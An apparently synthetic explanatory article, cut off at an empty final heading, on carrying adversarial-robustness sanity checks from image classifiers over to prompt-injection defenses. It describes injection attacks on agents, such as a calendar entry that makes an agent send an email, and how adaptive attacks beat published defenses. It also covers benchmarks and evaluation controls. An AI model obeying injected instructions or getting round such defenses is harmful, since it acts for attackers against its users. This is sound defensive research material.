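# Applying the Sanity Checks of Image Adversarial Robustness to Prompt Injection Defenses

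## The image-robustness checks and what prompt injection is

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. The attacker plants instructions in an email, a web page, the result of a tool call or other text that the model will read while working for someone else, hoping the model will follow them. Researchers have proposed many defenses, and the usual evidence for one is a test in which attacks fail. That evidence is ambiguous, because attacks also fail when they are weak or the tester runs them incorrectly.

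People who study image classifiers ran into this problem some years earlier, and part of their answer was a set of sanity checks. A sanity check is a relation between attack results that must hold, whatever the defense, if the evaluator ran the attacks properly. For example, giving the attacker a larger allowance should never lower the success rate. The checks were developed for images, and some rely on features of images that text lacks, so this section describes the image setting first.

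### Adversarial images and gradient attacks

An adversarial image is a picture that an attacker has changed slightly so that a classifier, a program that assigns each picture a label, gets it wrong. Given a natural image x with true label y, the attacker looks for an image x′ within a distance ε of x that the classifier mislabels. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change allowed under the threat model, which states the goals, knowledge and capabilities of the attacker whom the defense has to withstand. Many studies measure distance with the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. On a scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every colour value of every pixel by up to 8 of its 255 steps, which a viewer hardly notices.

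The budget is based on the assumption that changes this small leave the true label unchanged. Real attackers need not stay within the budget, and Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call the resulting threat model highly limited. They keep it because it lets them define robustness precisely as the worst loss that any x′ within the budget can cause, averaged over images. Computing that worst case exactly is usually intractable, so evaluators estimate it by attacking the model, which can make the estimate too low but not too high. A successful attack proves that a misclassified x′ exists, but a failed attack doesn't prove that there is none, because it may have searched badly.

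The strongest searches on images use gradients. A white-box attacker, who has full access to the model's weights, can compute for each pixel the direction of change that makes the classifier's error larger. The one-step attack, known as the Fast Gradient Sign attack, moves every pixel by the whole budget at once:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ℓ(f(x), y))

Here f is the classifier and ℓ is the loss, the measure of its error. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps of size α instead. It works out the gradient afresh at each new image and trims the total change back to the budget every time:

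x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = x + clip( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ℓ(f(x⁽ᵗ⁾), y)) − x, −ε, ε )

PGD-20 means PGD with 20 such steps. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, so they have to estimate the gradient from many queries, search without a gradient, or build x′ on a substitute network and try it on the target. The last method often works.

### The five warning signs

All of this assumes that following the gradient leads to adversarial images. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that many defenses had damaged the gradient without removing the adversarial images. They described three causes of this effect, which they called obfuscated gradients. A defense can contain an operation with no usable derivative, such as rounding. It can add randomness, so that a gradient computed on one random draw points the wrong way on the next. Or it can chain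 so many computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes.

To see how common the effect was, they examined the nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks designed to work around those gradients defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, each under the threat model set in the defense's own paper. The other two used adversarial training, which means training the classifier on adversarial images. One kept only 47% accuracy at a budget of 0.031, and the other kept only 15% at 0.015.

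The same paper lists five kinds of behavior that should make a reader suspect the attack:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones. The iterative search has probably got stuck.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones, although the white-box attacker has strictly more to work with.
- Unbounded attacks fall short of 100% success. With no limit on the change, no classifier should hold out.
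- Random sampling within the budget, with 100,000 points or more, finds adversarial images where gradient attacks found none.
- A larger budget does not bring more success.

Athalye and colleagues add that the list may not characterize every case of a spoiled gradient.

The original paper on thermometer encoding, one of the seven defenses, contained a warning sign. The encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that on a ten-level scale 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Because it jumps from level to level, it has no useful derivative. Its inventors combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, against a white-box attack of their own design with a budget of 0.031. They also reported that a black-box attack, which used images built on a different network, lowered accuracy to 67%, so the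 attack without access to the model did better than the one with access. Athalye and colleagues then replaced the jumps with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, and accuracy fell to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieved without the encoding.

### Why a reversed result points to the attack

Most of these signs come from the same reasoning. If a stronger attacker can do everything a weaker one can, the stronger attacker's best attack succeeds at least as often as the weaker one's. For example, an image within 8/255 of the original is also within 16/255 of it. An attacker who has the weights can ignore them and only send queries or guess at random, and an attacker allowed twenty steps can stop after one.

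That inequality concerns the best possible attacks, but an evaluator measures only the attacks they ran, so each measured success rate is a lower bound on the best possible one. If the weaker attacker has a higher measured success rate than the stronger one, the stronger attacker's search missed an attack that was available to it, and the robustness figure based on that search is too high. This inference does not depend on how the defense works or on the inputs being images. It does require that every attack available to the weaker attacker is also available to the stronger one, and that both are evaluated on the same test cases with the same scoring.

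Passing the checks does not show that a defense is robust. Two bad searches can produce results in the right order if one is slightly worse than the other, and a better attack can still break a defense that passes every check.

The unbounded attack is a little different because the evaluator knows the right answer beforehand. An attacker with no limit can replace the image with one from another class, so the attack must succeed 100% of the time. Even a budget of 0.5 is enough to turn any image uniform gray, which leaves a classifier no better than guessing. Laboratory scientists would call this a positive control, a test run to show that the attack can succeed where it should.

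### The 2019 checklist

Carlini and colleagues built the signs into a much longer checklist, which they intended as a living document. The published version is dated 18 February 2019. One of its three tiers covers severe flaws, which can invalidate a robustness claim altogether. These include a vague threat model, no adaptive attack (one designed or tuned against the particular defense), and no reported accuracy without an attack. The same tier includes the basic sanity tests: iterative attacks must beat single-step ones, attack success must rise with the budget, and accuracy must fall to the level of guessing at high distortion. Evaluators should also plot attack success against budget and extend the curve until it reaches 100%.

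The common pitfalls do not apply to every defense. They include leaving out gradient-free attacks and attacks transferred from a substitute network, both of which should succeed less often than white-box attacks. They also include stopping the search too early, which evaluators can check by doubling the number of steps and seeing whether the success rate still rises. The tier of special cases contains the random-noise test, here with 10,000 or more draws per image, and advice to try any newly invented attack on a model already known to be broken, since it is easy to design an attack that would not work on any model.

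The checklist also covers how to compare attacks. Suppose one attack fools the model on half of the images and another fools it on the other half. Each has a 50% success rate, but together they break every image. Under the checklist, evaluators therefore take the best attack on each image and then average over images, instead of averaging each attack separately. Comparing results image by image also makes the test of weak against strong attackers stricter, because a single image that only the weaker attacker can break counts as a reversal, even if the stronger attacker has the higher average success rate.

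Carlini and colleagues describe the checklist's items as "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation and ask readers not to follow it blindly. They expect that some worthless defenses would satisfy every item, and they point out that some of the strongest known defenses do not. Their example of the latter is the adversarial training method of Madry and colleagues, which kept 47% accuracy in the 2018 study. Madry and colleagues had run the tests for all five warning signs, so the items left unsatisfied are not among those tests. Carlini and colleagues also suggest trying a defense on at least one kind of data other than images, and they single out language as very different because text comes in discrete units.

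### The checks on one image defense

*Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) runs all five checks on its own defense and reports the results. The defense is a variant of adversarial training that allows smaller changes to pixels with little influence on the classifier's output and keeps the full budget for the rest. The test set is CIFAR-10, with a standard budget of 8/255. Accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly, so lower accuracy means a more successful attack.

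| Attack | Budget ε | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.42% |
| White-box, 1 step | 8/255 | 76.31% |
| Black-box, 20 steps on a substitute network | 8/255 | 59.17% |
| White-box, 20 steps | 8/255 | 43.65% |
| White-box, 20 steps | 16/255 | 10.70% |
| White-box, 20 steps | 32/255 | 0.49% |
| White-box, 20 steps | 64/255 | 0% |
| White-box, 20 steps | 255/255 | 0% |

Every comparison comes out in the expected order. One attack step lowers the classifier's accuracy by about 7 points and twenty steps lower it by about 40, so the one-step result alone would have made the defense look almost completely successful. The black-box attacker, who built images on a network of the same design with ordinary adversarial training, was less successful than the attacker who had the real weights. Accuracy falls steadily as the perturbation budget grows. At 16/255 it is close to the 10% expected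 from guessing among ten classes, and it then falls to zero, because an attacker can push the classifier into more errors than random guessing would produce.

The random-sampling check is weaker than the others. For images that had withstood PGD, Zhang and colleagues drew 100 random points within the perturbation budget and found no adversarial image among them. The 2018 paper suggests a thousand times as many points, and a sample of 100 would miss all but the most obvious failures.

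Raising the attack from 20 steps to 100 lowers accuracy only from 43.65% to 42.93%, so the 20-step attack had nearly converged. AutoAttack, a standard bundle of three white-box attacks and one black-box attack, lowers it to 41.74% at the same perturbation budget. The 20-step figure was therefore about two points too high, an ordinary gap and far smaller than thermometer encoding's fall from 80% to 30%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their method does not cause obfuscated gradients. The checks support a slightly weaker claim, that none of the known symptoms appeared.

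### Prompt injection

Prompt injection mostly targets agents. An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools, which are functions for tasks such as reading mail, paying bills or searching the web. It chooses a tool, reads the result and chooses again until the task is done. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) give an example in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. A user asked who else was coming to a networking event on 26 May. The agent looked up the calendar, where the entry for that day contained an attacker's text, written to look like a high-priority order from an administrator. It told the agent to drop the calendar lookup and send a specific email to a specific address. The agent, which ran on a small open model, sent the email.

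It could happen because the software turns the whole exchange into a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. Special marker tokens show where the system's instructions end and where the user's request or a tool's output begins, but nothing in the architecture keeps these parts separate, so the attacker's sentence passes through the same computation as the user's request. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) attributes the weakness to the lack of any formal way for the model to tell instructions from data.

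Some authors also use "prompt injection" for cases where the person typing overrides the system's instructions, and call the version in the calendar example "indirect prompt injection". Here the term always means text placed in data that the model reads. The user is the victim of a prompt injection, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker and tries to get forbidden content out of the model.

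Threat models for prompt injection, like those for images, specify the attacker's goal, capability and knowledge. The goal is to make the agent take a specific action, such as transferring money or emailing private data. The attacker can write to something the agent will read. The attacker's knowledge varies more than it does with images. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes white-box access, black-box access that includes the model's output probabilities, and black-box access to the finished text alone. Hofer and colleagues also consider whether the attacker knows which task the user will set or has to write one injection that works across many tasks. Neither paper's threat model puts a distance limit like ε on the injected text.

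Both papers do assume that the attacker knows how the system works, a rule that the image researchers insisted on and had taken from cryptography. Such a defense-aware attacker may or may not have the model's weights. The difference matters in practice for text, because many of the best-known models are available only through a company's interface, and outsiders cannot compute their gradients.

### AgentDojo and how it counts success

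Much of the evidence on prompt injection defenses comes from AgentDojo, a test environment by Debenedetti and colleagues. It simulates four workplaces for an agent: an office suite (email, calendar and files), a Slack messaging account, a travel agency and a bank. Each has user tasks, which the user asks for, and injection tasks, which the attacker wants done. In the office suite, for example, one user task is "How many appointments do I have today?" and one injection task is to send a security code to the attacker's address.

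A scenario, the unit for counting, is one user task paired with one injection task. The first version paired every user task with every injection task in the same workplace. The office suite had 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks, Slack had 21 and 5, travel had 20 and 7, and banking had 16 and 9, which makes 240 + 105 + 140 + 144 = 629 scenarios. Hofer and colleagues report that the number of combinations had passed 900 by 2026.

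The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of scenarios in which the agent carries out the injection task. Some studies instead use the share of submitted injections that succeed. Utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes with the defense in place. A short program checks whether each task was carried out by inspecting the simulated mailbox or bank account after the run. Debenedetti and colleagues chose this over a language model judge because an injection strong enough to take over the agent might also take over the judge.

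Their first attack was a fixed message telling the agent that it had to do another important task before the user's. Against GPT-4o, then the model with the best utility among those they could test in depth, the attack succeeded in 47.7% of scenarios when the message correctly named the user and the model. In the Slack scenarios, the rate was 92%. One travel injection task never succeeded, partly because it asked for two things, booking the most expensive hotel in Paris and emailing the user's personal details. The agent often did only one of them, which counts as a failed attack. A success rate of zero can therefore mean either that the agent resisted the attack or that the attacker's task was too hard for it.

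When Debenedetti and colleagues tried four fixed messages in each scenario and counted the attack as successful if any of them worked, the success rate rose by about another 10 percentage points. This applies the 2019 checklist's best-attack-per-image rule to scenarios instead of images.

AgentDojo remains in wide use. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested 13 models from six providers in its four workplaces, and *StepGuard* (2026) used it to test a guard model. *StepGuard* also used AgentDyn, a newer environment with longer workflows, where some instructions in third-party text help with the task.

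A fixed message like the one above is a static attack, written without regard to the defense under test. Debenedetti and colleagues warned that it is very easy to build a defense that stops any one specific attack, and they designed the environment so that others could add adaptive ones. Nasr and colleagues later tuned attacks to each of 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections, and got success rates above 90% for most of them. Most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

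### The families of defenses

Nasr and colleagues sort the defenses they defeated into four families. Prompting defenses change only the text given to the model. For example, prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after each tool result. Another prompting defense puts tool results between special delimiters and tells the model to ignore any instructions inside them. Training defenses, such as StruQ and MetaSecAlign, fine-tune the model on examples of attacks so that it learns to ignore injected instructions.

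Filtering defenses run a separate detector on the model's inputs or outputs. Protect AI's detector and PromptGuard are small classifiers trained on known injections and harmless text, and the guard model in *StepGuard* runs just before a tool does. Secret-knowledge defenses depend on something the attacker presumably does not know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and flags the text if the model does not return the key. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless summarizing request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, they must have come from the data.

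A fifth approach leaves the model just as susceptible to injection but restricts what the agent can do. In a simple example, AgentDojo's tool filter, the model picks the tools it needs for the user's task before it sees any untrusted data, and it loses access to the rest. An agent that has only a tool for reading email cannot send one, whatever the injected text says. The filter lowered the fixed message's success rate against GPT-4o to 7.5%. It does not help when the agent cannot plan its tools in advance, or when the tools for the user's task are also enough for the attacker's, as they are in 17% of AgentDojo's scenarios.

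## Three views on whether the checks transfer

Researchers disagree about what kind of problem prompt injection is, and the answer affects which image checks carry over. Some see it as adversarial machine learning with text in place of pixels, so they think the checks apply and that most defense evaluations have neglected them. Others think that testing a language-model defense is closer to computer security, where experts break systems by hand and nothing corresponds to ε. A third group designs agents whose software limits what they can do, and claims that certain attacks on these agents cannot succeed. They base this claim on the system's design rather than on the results of test attacks.

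Researchers often hold more than one of these views. Nicholas Carlini, who worked on both image papers behind the checks, has co-written a paper supporting each view. So has Florian Tramèr, who worked on AgentDojo.

### Adversarial machine learning with text

In an October 2025 paper that later appeared at USENIX Security 2026, Nasr and colleagues argue that evaluators should adapt their attacks to each defense and search with a lot of computing power, as image researchers had learned to do. They object that authors usually test defenses with either a fixed set of harmful strings or an automated search that uses little computing power and wasn't designed for that defense. A real attacker who has studied the defense will not limit themselves to either.

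"The Attacker Moves Second" tested 12 defenses, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks, choosing from four kinds of attack for each one. The first uses gradients to swap tokens. The second trains a language model by reinforcement learning to write injections that work. In the third, a language model rewrites its most promising earlier attempts. The fourth was a contest with $20,000 in prizes for people who could defeat the defenses. The automated attacks all propose candidate texts, score them against the defended system, keep the best and repeat from there. PGD on images works in much the same way, except that the gradient determines the next candidate.

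Attack success rates rose above 90% for most defenses. The rate against MetaSecAlign went from 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks to 96% under the adaptive search. Nasr and colleagues point out that image defenses failed for the same reasons. Training a classifier on a fixed set of weak adversarial images never made it robust to stronger ones. Adding a separate detector did not help much either, because an attacker could fool both at once.

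These results show that the original tests were too weak, but not that the five warning signs would have exposed the weakness. An author who runs one fixed attack that fails has no second result to compare it with, so a weaker attack cannot be seen to beat a stronger one. Such an evaluation does clearly fail the 2019 checklist's requirement for an adaptive attack. Comparing attacks becomes useful, for text as for images, once an author has run several of different strengths.

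*AutoDojo* (2026) adds more recent evidence that testing with fixed attacks overstates protection. This benchmark optimizes injections for each agent and defense, using only whether each injection succeeded as feedback. With few queries and no access to the model's weights, it achieved higher success rates than fixed attacks against many defenses that had looked strong.

If prompt injection resembles the image problem this closely, adversarial training should help against it too. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests this. David Wagner co-wrote both this paper and the 2018 paper on obfuscated gradients. For each training example, *SecPO* searches for strong injections, keeps the strongest of 240 and trains the model to ignore it. Earlier methods trained the model to stay close to the undefended model's response to the injected text, which preserved some of the weakness. *SecPO*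 instead trains it to stay close to the undefended model's response to the same text without the injection.

They then ran the search attack from *The Attacker Moves Second* on AgentDojo, with 800 attempts per task. It succeeded in 8.8% of cases, compared with 78.8% against MetaSecAlign. That is a large improvement, but image researchers learned to question such numbers because a better attack could raise them.

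### Closer to computer security

Nasr and colleagues draw on the history of image attacks, but they conclude that testing language-model defenses is closer to computer security. Image researchers had clean definitions and strong automated attacks, whereas computer security experts often write an attack by hand for one system. The contest supports the comparison, since participants defeated every challenge, including some where the automated search had failed.

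Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue more fully, in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, that the move to language models has made adversarial problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. They break this down into seven difficulties and find six of them in prompt injection. The exception is telling one piece of training data from another, which matters more for privacy.

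One of the six is the lack of a limit on the attacker. Image researchers limit how much an attacker can change a picture, because a classifier that answers "dog" after the attacker swaps a cat for a dog hasn't been fooled. A prompt injection attacker can write anything in the text they control. They can hide an instruction inside harmless material or steer the agent gradually over several turns. Rando and colleagues conclude that it is hard to set up a standard small problem for comparing defenses.

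Rando and colleagues also doubt that automated attacks are strong enough. Text comes in discrete tokens, so an attacker cannot nudge it in the direction of a gradient, and they describe the search as extremely inefficient and close to random. Agents make the search harder still, because they call several tools in a row and the researcher often cannot see what happens between calls. This part of the argument is weaker now than when the paper first appeared in February 2025. By October of that year, Nasr and colleagues had built automated attacks that produced readable injections and defeated most of the defenses they tried. But they warned that these attacks were less reliable than PGD, and human attackers were still doing better.

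Sometimes it is unclear what counts as an injection. Nasr and colleagues got past Data Sentinel, the secret-key detector, with text that redefined the terms of the model's task instead of openly replacing it. They expect such changes to be very hard to detect.

The sanity checks mostly compare one search with another, so they can't show what a skilled person would have found. Nasr and colleagues therefore advise authors to spend time trying to break their own defense by hand and to release it in a form that other people can easily attack.

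Rando and colleagues still think measurement is possible. They mention that researchers could study bounded text problems, such as attacks limited to a fixed-length prefix or to small edits of a sentence. Most researchers have preferred to study unlimited attackers, because real attackers are unlimited. For scientific purposes, Rando and colleagues recommend narrow, formally defined problems, which would restore something like a budget. Prompt injection should be easier to treat this way than jailbreaks because, as they acknowledge, the attacker's goal is often clear, and a program can check whether an agent sent an email.

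### Security argued from the design

Better training and detectors can make attacks rarer, but they do not rule them out. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as they depend on current language models. They recommend building more limited agents, designed so that once an agent has read untrusted text, it is "impossible" for that text to trigger an action with harmful side effects.

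Their example is an assistant whose user asks it to send today's schedule to his boss. Before reading the calendar, the assistant commits to two steps: read today's entries, then email the boss at a fixed address. An attacker's text in a calendar entry arrives too late to add a step or change the address, but it can still change the email's contents.

Three of these researchers also worked on CaMeL, the system presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). In CaMeL, a model that never reads untrusted data writes the whole plan in advance, and ordinary software checks each tool call against a security policy. *CaMeLoT* (2026) builds on CaMeL with temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, so that software can check properties of a plan before running it.

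*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025), from Microsoft, contrasts such designs with "probabilistic" defenses, which may catch an attack but don't guarantee it. The paper's own system, FIDES, labels each piece of data by whether it came from a trusted source. Suppose a user asks for a summary of recent emails and one of them contains an attacker's instruction. After the agent reads that email, its context carries the untrusted label, and the software refuses any call that would send mail to an outside address, whether or not the model noticed the attack.

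With appropriate policies, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo. When Costa and colleagues switched the policy checks off, practical attacks became possible again, which is good evidence that the protection came from the policies and not from the language model. The main argument, however, is a formal model of what such label tracking can enforce, which the benchmark result only illustrates. The argument applies equally to injections that nobody has tried, because if the software never makes a certain call, the attacker's wording and number of attempts don't matter.

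Meta applies similar reasoning in its guidance for developers, the Agents Rule of Two, which it presents as an interim measure until robustness research advances. Meta says that following the rule "deterministically" reduces the severity of security risks. This claim is about how much harm an attack can do, not how often attacks succeed.

A guarantee covers only what the design controls. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with CaMeL, adapts the approach to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. A model that never sees the screen writes the whole plan, so Foerster and colleagues call injecting a new action "structurally impossible". But an attacker can still influence which branch of the plan the agent takes. For example, a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement can lead it to click through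 to a malicious website. Foerster and colleagues expect every defense against this kind of manipulation in such agents to be probabilistic.

Fixed plans also restrict what an agent can accomplish. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, argue that agents in realistic settings have to revise their plans and policies as they go, if only because software fails in unexpected ways. AgentDojo mostly misses this problem, since only 6 of its 97 user tasks require such revision. Untrusted text can influence a revised plan, so someone or something has to decide whether the change is harmless. Xiang and colleagues think a language model will sometimes have to make that decision, but that it should see only narrow, structured information. Even a perfect model would sometimes not be enough. If a web page tells a coding agent to install a package that looks relevant,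 the agent may have no way to know what its user would accept.

Xiang and colleagues complain that the evidence for these designs comes mostly from fixed attacks. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) make the same complaint in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. They cite CaMeL, which completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% without the defense, and allowed no successful injection within its threat model. The 12 defenses that Nasr and colleagues tested had also looked good against fixed attacks earlier. Narisetty and colleagues overstate the point when they write that every such system has faced only fixed attacks, because they acknowledge elsewhere that the designers of one system, Progent, built adaptive attacks against it.

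They then tested Progent themselves, using AgentDojo and a small open model. Progent checks each tool call against a list of permissions. It reduced the average success rate of the fixed attack from 25.8% to 4.2% over three runs, and an adaptive attack they wrote by hand reached 2.6%. They describe this as a single small data point, consistent with the idea that such designs are harder to attack.

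The image checks suggest more caution. An attacker who knows about the defense can always send the fixed message, so the best adaptive attack should do at least as well as the fixed one. If both covered the same scenarios, either the difference is noise or the adaptive attack was weaker than it should have been. We therefore learn little from the test about a determined attacker. Such an attacker might also attack the language model that writes Progent's permissions. Xiang and colleagues identify this model as a weak point because it reads unrestricted text from outside.

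### Where the views part

Four disputed points determine which checks have a counterpart for prompt injection. One is whether there is any setting in which the attack must win. For images, it must win once the limit on ε is removed. Anyone who regards prompt injection as the same problem will want an equivalent setting, to show that the attack works at all. But a prompt injection attacker controls only the data and cannot replace the user's request. Chen and colleagues describe an ideal model that responds exactly as it would if the injection were absent. Nobody has built one, but the definition of the problem doesn't rule it out, and even an attacker with unlimited space for the injection would fail against it. The attacker would also fail against an agent that has no tool for the action the attacker wants.

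A second dispute is whether evaluators can rank attackers by budget. For images, ε provides a natural order. For text, the number of attempts does too, since an attacker allowed 800 attempts can stop after the first. Skill at social engineering is harder to place on such a scale, and Rando and colleagues would add that the strongest attacks often depend on it. A success rate that stays at zero as the budget grows would suggest a broken attack on an image classifier, but on an agent that is secure by design, it may mean that the design works.

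People also draw different conclusions from a failed automated attack. On images, a long PGD run that stops improving is meaningful evidence of robustness, though not proof. Nasr and colleagues are more cautious about text, writing that an evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken". People who treat prompt injection as a computer security problem want skilled humans to attack the defense before they draw any conclusion. For a design with a formal argument behind it, a failed attack adds little, but a successful one shows that an assumption was wrong or that the software has a bug. Narisetty and colleagues want more attacks on such designs because the formal argument alone can't show whether its assumptions hold in practice.

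The last point is whether the defender claims an attack success rate or a guarantee. A rate such as 8.8% within 800 attempts depends on the attacks used, so the defender has to show that those attacks were good, which is the purpose of the sanity checks. The rate also holds only for that number of attempts. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where the success rate rose from 4.7% after one attempt to 63.0% after a hundred.

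Evaluating a guarantee involves different questions, such as whether the data is labeled correctly and whether the policy forbids the harmful action. Many systems need both kinds of evaluation. In the computer-use agent that Foerster and colleagues built, the set of possible actions is guaranteed, but resistance to fake buttons is measured as a rate. An evaluator could apply the checks to attacks that use fake buttons, and expect attempts to inject new actions to fail regardless of the attacker's effort.

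## Should an unlimited attack always succeed?

An unlimited attack on an image classifier should always succeed. Without the limit ε on the perturbation, the attacker can replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog. The label is still "cat", so the scoring program will count the classifier's correct answer, "dog", as an error. The attacker needs no gradients or knowledge of the classifier.

The uniform gray image sets a numerical limit on accuracy. With ten equally common classes, any classifier will be right about 10% of the time at a budget of 0.5, so an evaluation that reports much higher accuracy must contain a mistake. Carlini and colleagues give a similar limit for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The median digit is less than 9 away, in Euclidean distance, from some digit with a different label, so nobody can credibly claim that a typical digit stays safe at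 greater distances.

In this check, an "unlimited" attacker may change the pixels by any amount but can't change anything else. Carlini and colleagues mention that a truly unconstrained attacker could flip bits in the network's weights, which no defense against adversarial images tries to prevent.

### Why injection has no such setting

In prompt injection, the attacker is limited only in where they can place text, so the evaluator has no ε to remove. *AutoDojo* comes closest to setting one. Its attacker can only fill a slot in the document and must leave the rest unchanged, because large alterations might arouse suspicion. This rule does not restrict the length or wording of the text in the slot.

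For unbounded image attacks, Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting how much distortion the attacker needed, since the success rate should always be 100%. Nasr and colleagues' contest produced a similar number for text by paying $200 to whoever found the shortest successful injection for each challenge. But length is a poor substitute for distortion, because a long fake invoice may look much more like the harmless text around it than a short, blunt order to email a file to a stranger.

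The bigger difference is that the right label for a picture depends only on the picture, while the right action for an agent depends on who asked for it. An attacker who controls the whole picture therefore controls the right label too. But an agent should email Mark if the user asks it to, and not if a stranger asks for the same email in a calendar entry. However much text the stranger adds, they are still not the user, so an ASR of zero against an unlimited attacker would be the correct result for the ideal model that Chen and colleagues describe.

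The part of the image check about random guessing doesn't carry over either. A classifier always returns one of a fixed set of labels, so its accuracy on inputs with no information is predictable. An agent can do nothing, ask a question, or call any of its tools with any arguments, so it will almost never email a particular address by accident. Random behavior therefore gives an ASR of about 0%, the same as a perfect defense. The exceptions are tests without tools, in which the attacker swaps one labeling task for another. Nasr and colleagues tested Data Sentinel by trying to make a model label messages as spam or normal when its task was to judge sentiment, and the reverse. Random guessing would score about 50% on balanced data, while their attack scored over 80%.

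### A theorem about longer prompts

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2023) proves that if a model has any chance of showing some behavior, then under certain assumptions there are prompts that bring it out, and the probability rises with the length of the prompt. If this applied to prompt injection, an attacker with unlimited space would always succeed, as in the image case, and a success rate of zero would point to a bad search.

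The proof treats the model as a mixture of two components, one badly behaved with a small weight α and one well behaved with weight 1 − α. Each piece of text in the prompt is evidence about which component is speaking. After a prompt s, the odds in favor of the bad component are

[α / (1 − α)] × [P₋(s) / P₊(s)]

where P₋(s) and P₊(s) are the probabilities that the bad and the good component would produce s. Suppose that α is one in a million and that the attacker can find sentences twice as likely under the bad component, even given the ones before. After 20 such sentences the odds are about even, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. After 30 they are about a thousand to one. A smaller α only makes the necessary prompt a little longer, since the length grows with the logarithm of 1/α.

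The theorem is a good reason to doubt that training alone will ever reduce the ASR to exactly zero, but it doesn't give evaluators a check they can run, because they can't easily confirm that a given model satisfies the mixture assumption. The ideal model doesn't satisfy it for injected text. It responds the same way whatever the stranger wrote, so adding more of the stranger's sentences never changes the odds. The theorem also covers only what a model writes, so it doesn't apply to software that refuses to send an email after the model has written the request.

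Even where the assumptions hold, the theorem only guarantees that a suitable prompt exists. The image argument is stronger because it includes an attack that anyone can carry out in a second. If a search for injections fails, the evaluator can't tell from the theorem whether the search was faulty or the right prompt was too long or too hard to find.

### Three positive controls

Evaluators can still run three kinds of positive controls for prompt injection. They test different parts of the evaluation, so evaluators need all three.

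In the **user-request control**, the evaluator gives the injection task to the agent as the user's own request. This is the closest equivalent to swapping the cat for a dog, because it changes the right answer. If the agent still doesn't do the task, its failure to do it for an attacker isn't evidence that it is secure. The task may be too hard, like AgentDojo's Paris hotel task, or the agent may lack the right tool.

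Such cases are common enough to distort results. In preliminary tests on AgentDojo's office suite, *AutoDojo* found that agents completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's in 52.9% of cases, apparently because the documents were too long. *AutoDojo* therefore dropped the suite. Nasr and colleagues found that Protect AI's detector misclassified some of the secrets the attacker was after as attacks and removed them from the text. The agent could not have sent those secrets, so they excluded the affected injection tasks from that detector's results.

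Evaluators should run this control both with and without the defense. *AutoDojo* cites an evaluation of CaMeL on AgentDyn in which the attack success rate and the share of user tasks completed were both zero for every model. An agent that does nothing is safe from injection, but it is also useless. The control can't detect a weak attack, however, since an evaluator who injected a blank line would still pass it.

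In a no-defense control, the evaluator runs the same attack on the same agent without the defense. If the attack succeeds, the injected text is reaching the model, the model is vulnerable, and the scoring program can detect a successful attack. If it fails, the evaluator can't credit the defense with stopping it. Without a defense, AgentDojo's fixed message succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 0.3% of *AutoDojo*'s cases, so any defense added to that model would have appeared effective against that message.

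Carlini and colleagues advise removing only the parts meant for security and keeping the rest. They warn that designers often add other components to repair a defense's side effects, and that one of these may be breaking the attack.

The results for PIGuard show a serious gap in this control. PIGuard is a small classifier that looks for injections, and in *AutoDojo* it deletes every sentence it flags before the agent reads the text. The fixed message succeeded in 58.6% of cases against GPT-4o mini with no defense and in none with PIGuard. That evaluation passes the control easily. However, an attack that searched for new wording succeeded in 28.0% of cases with PIGuard in place. The control showed that the fixed message could beat the model, but the evaluator also needed to know whether the attack could get past a filter.

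A broken-defense control tests an attack by running it against a version of the defense with a known flaw, much as the 2019 checklist advises for newly invented attacks. For defenses that rely on randomness, Carlini and colleagues suggest fixing the random choice, checking that the attack now succeeds, and then gradually restoring the randomness. For prompt injection, an evaluator could raise a detector's threshold until it flags almost nothing, or write a policy that allows email to any address. Costa and colleagues similarly turned off the policy checks in their information-flow system and found that attacks worked again.

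Success here shows that the attack can find and use a weakness in a defense, which neither of the other controls tests. But it shows this only for the kind of weakness the evaluator planted. For example, an attack that finds a permissive email policy may still miss a mistake in how the system labels data.

### A search that misses without a defense

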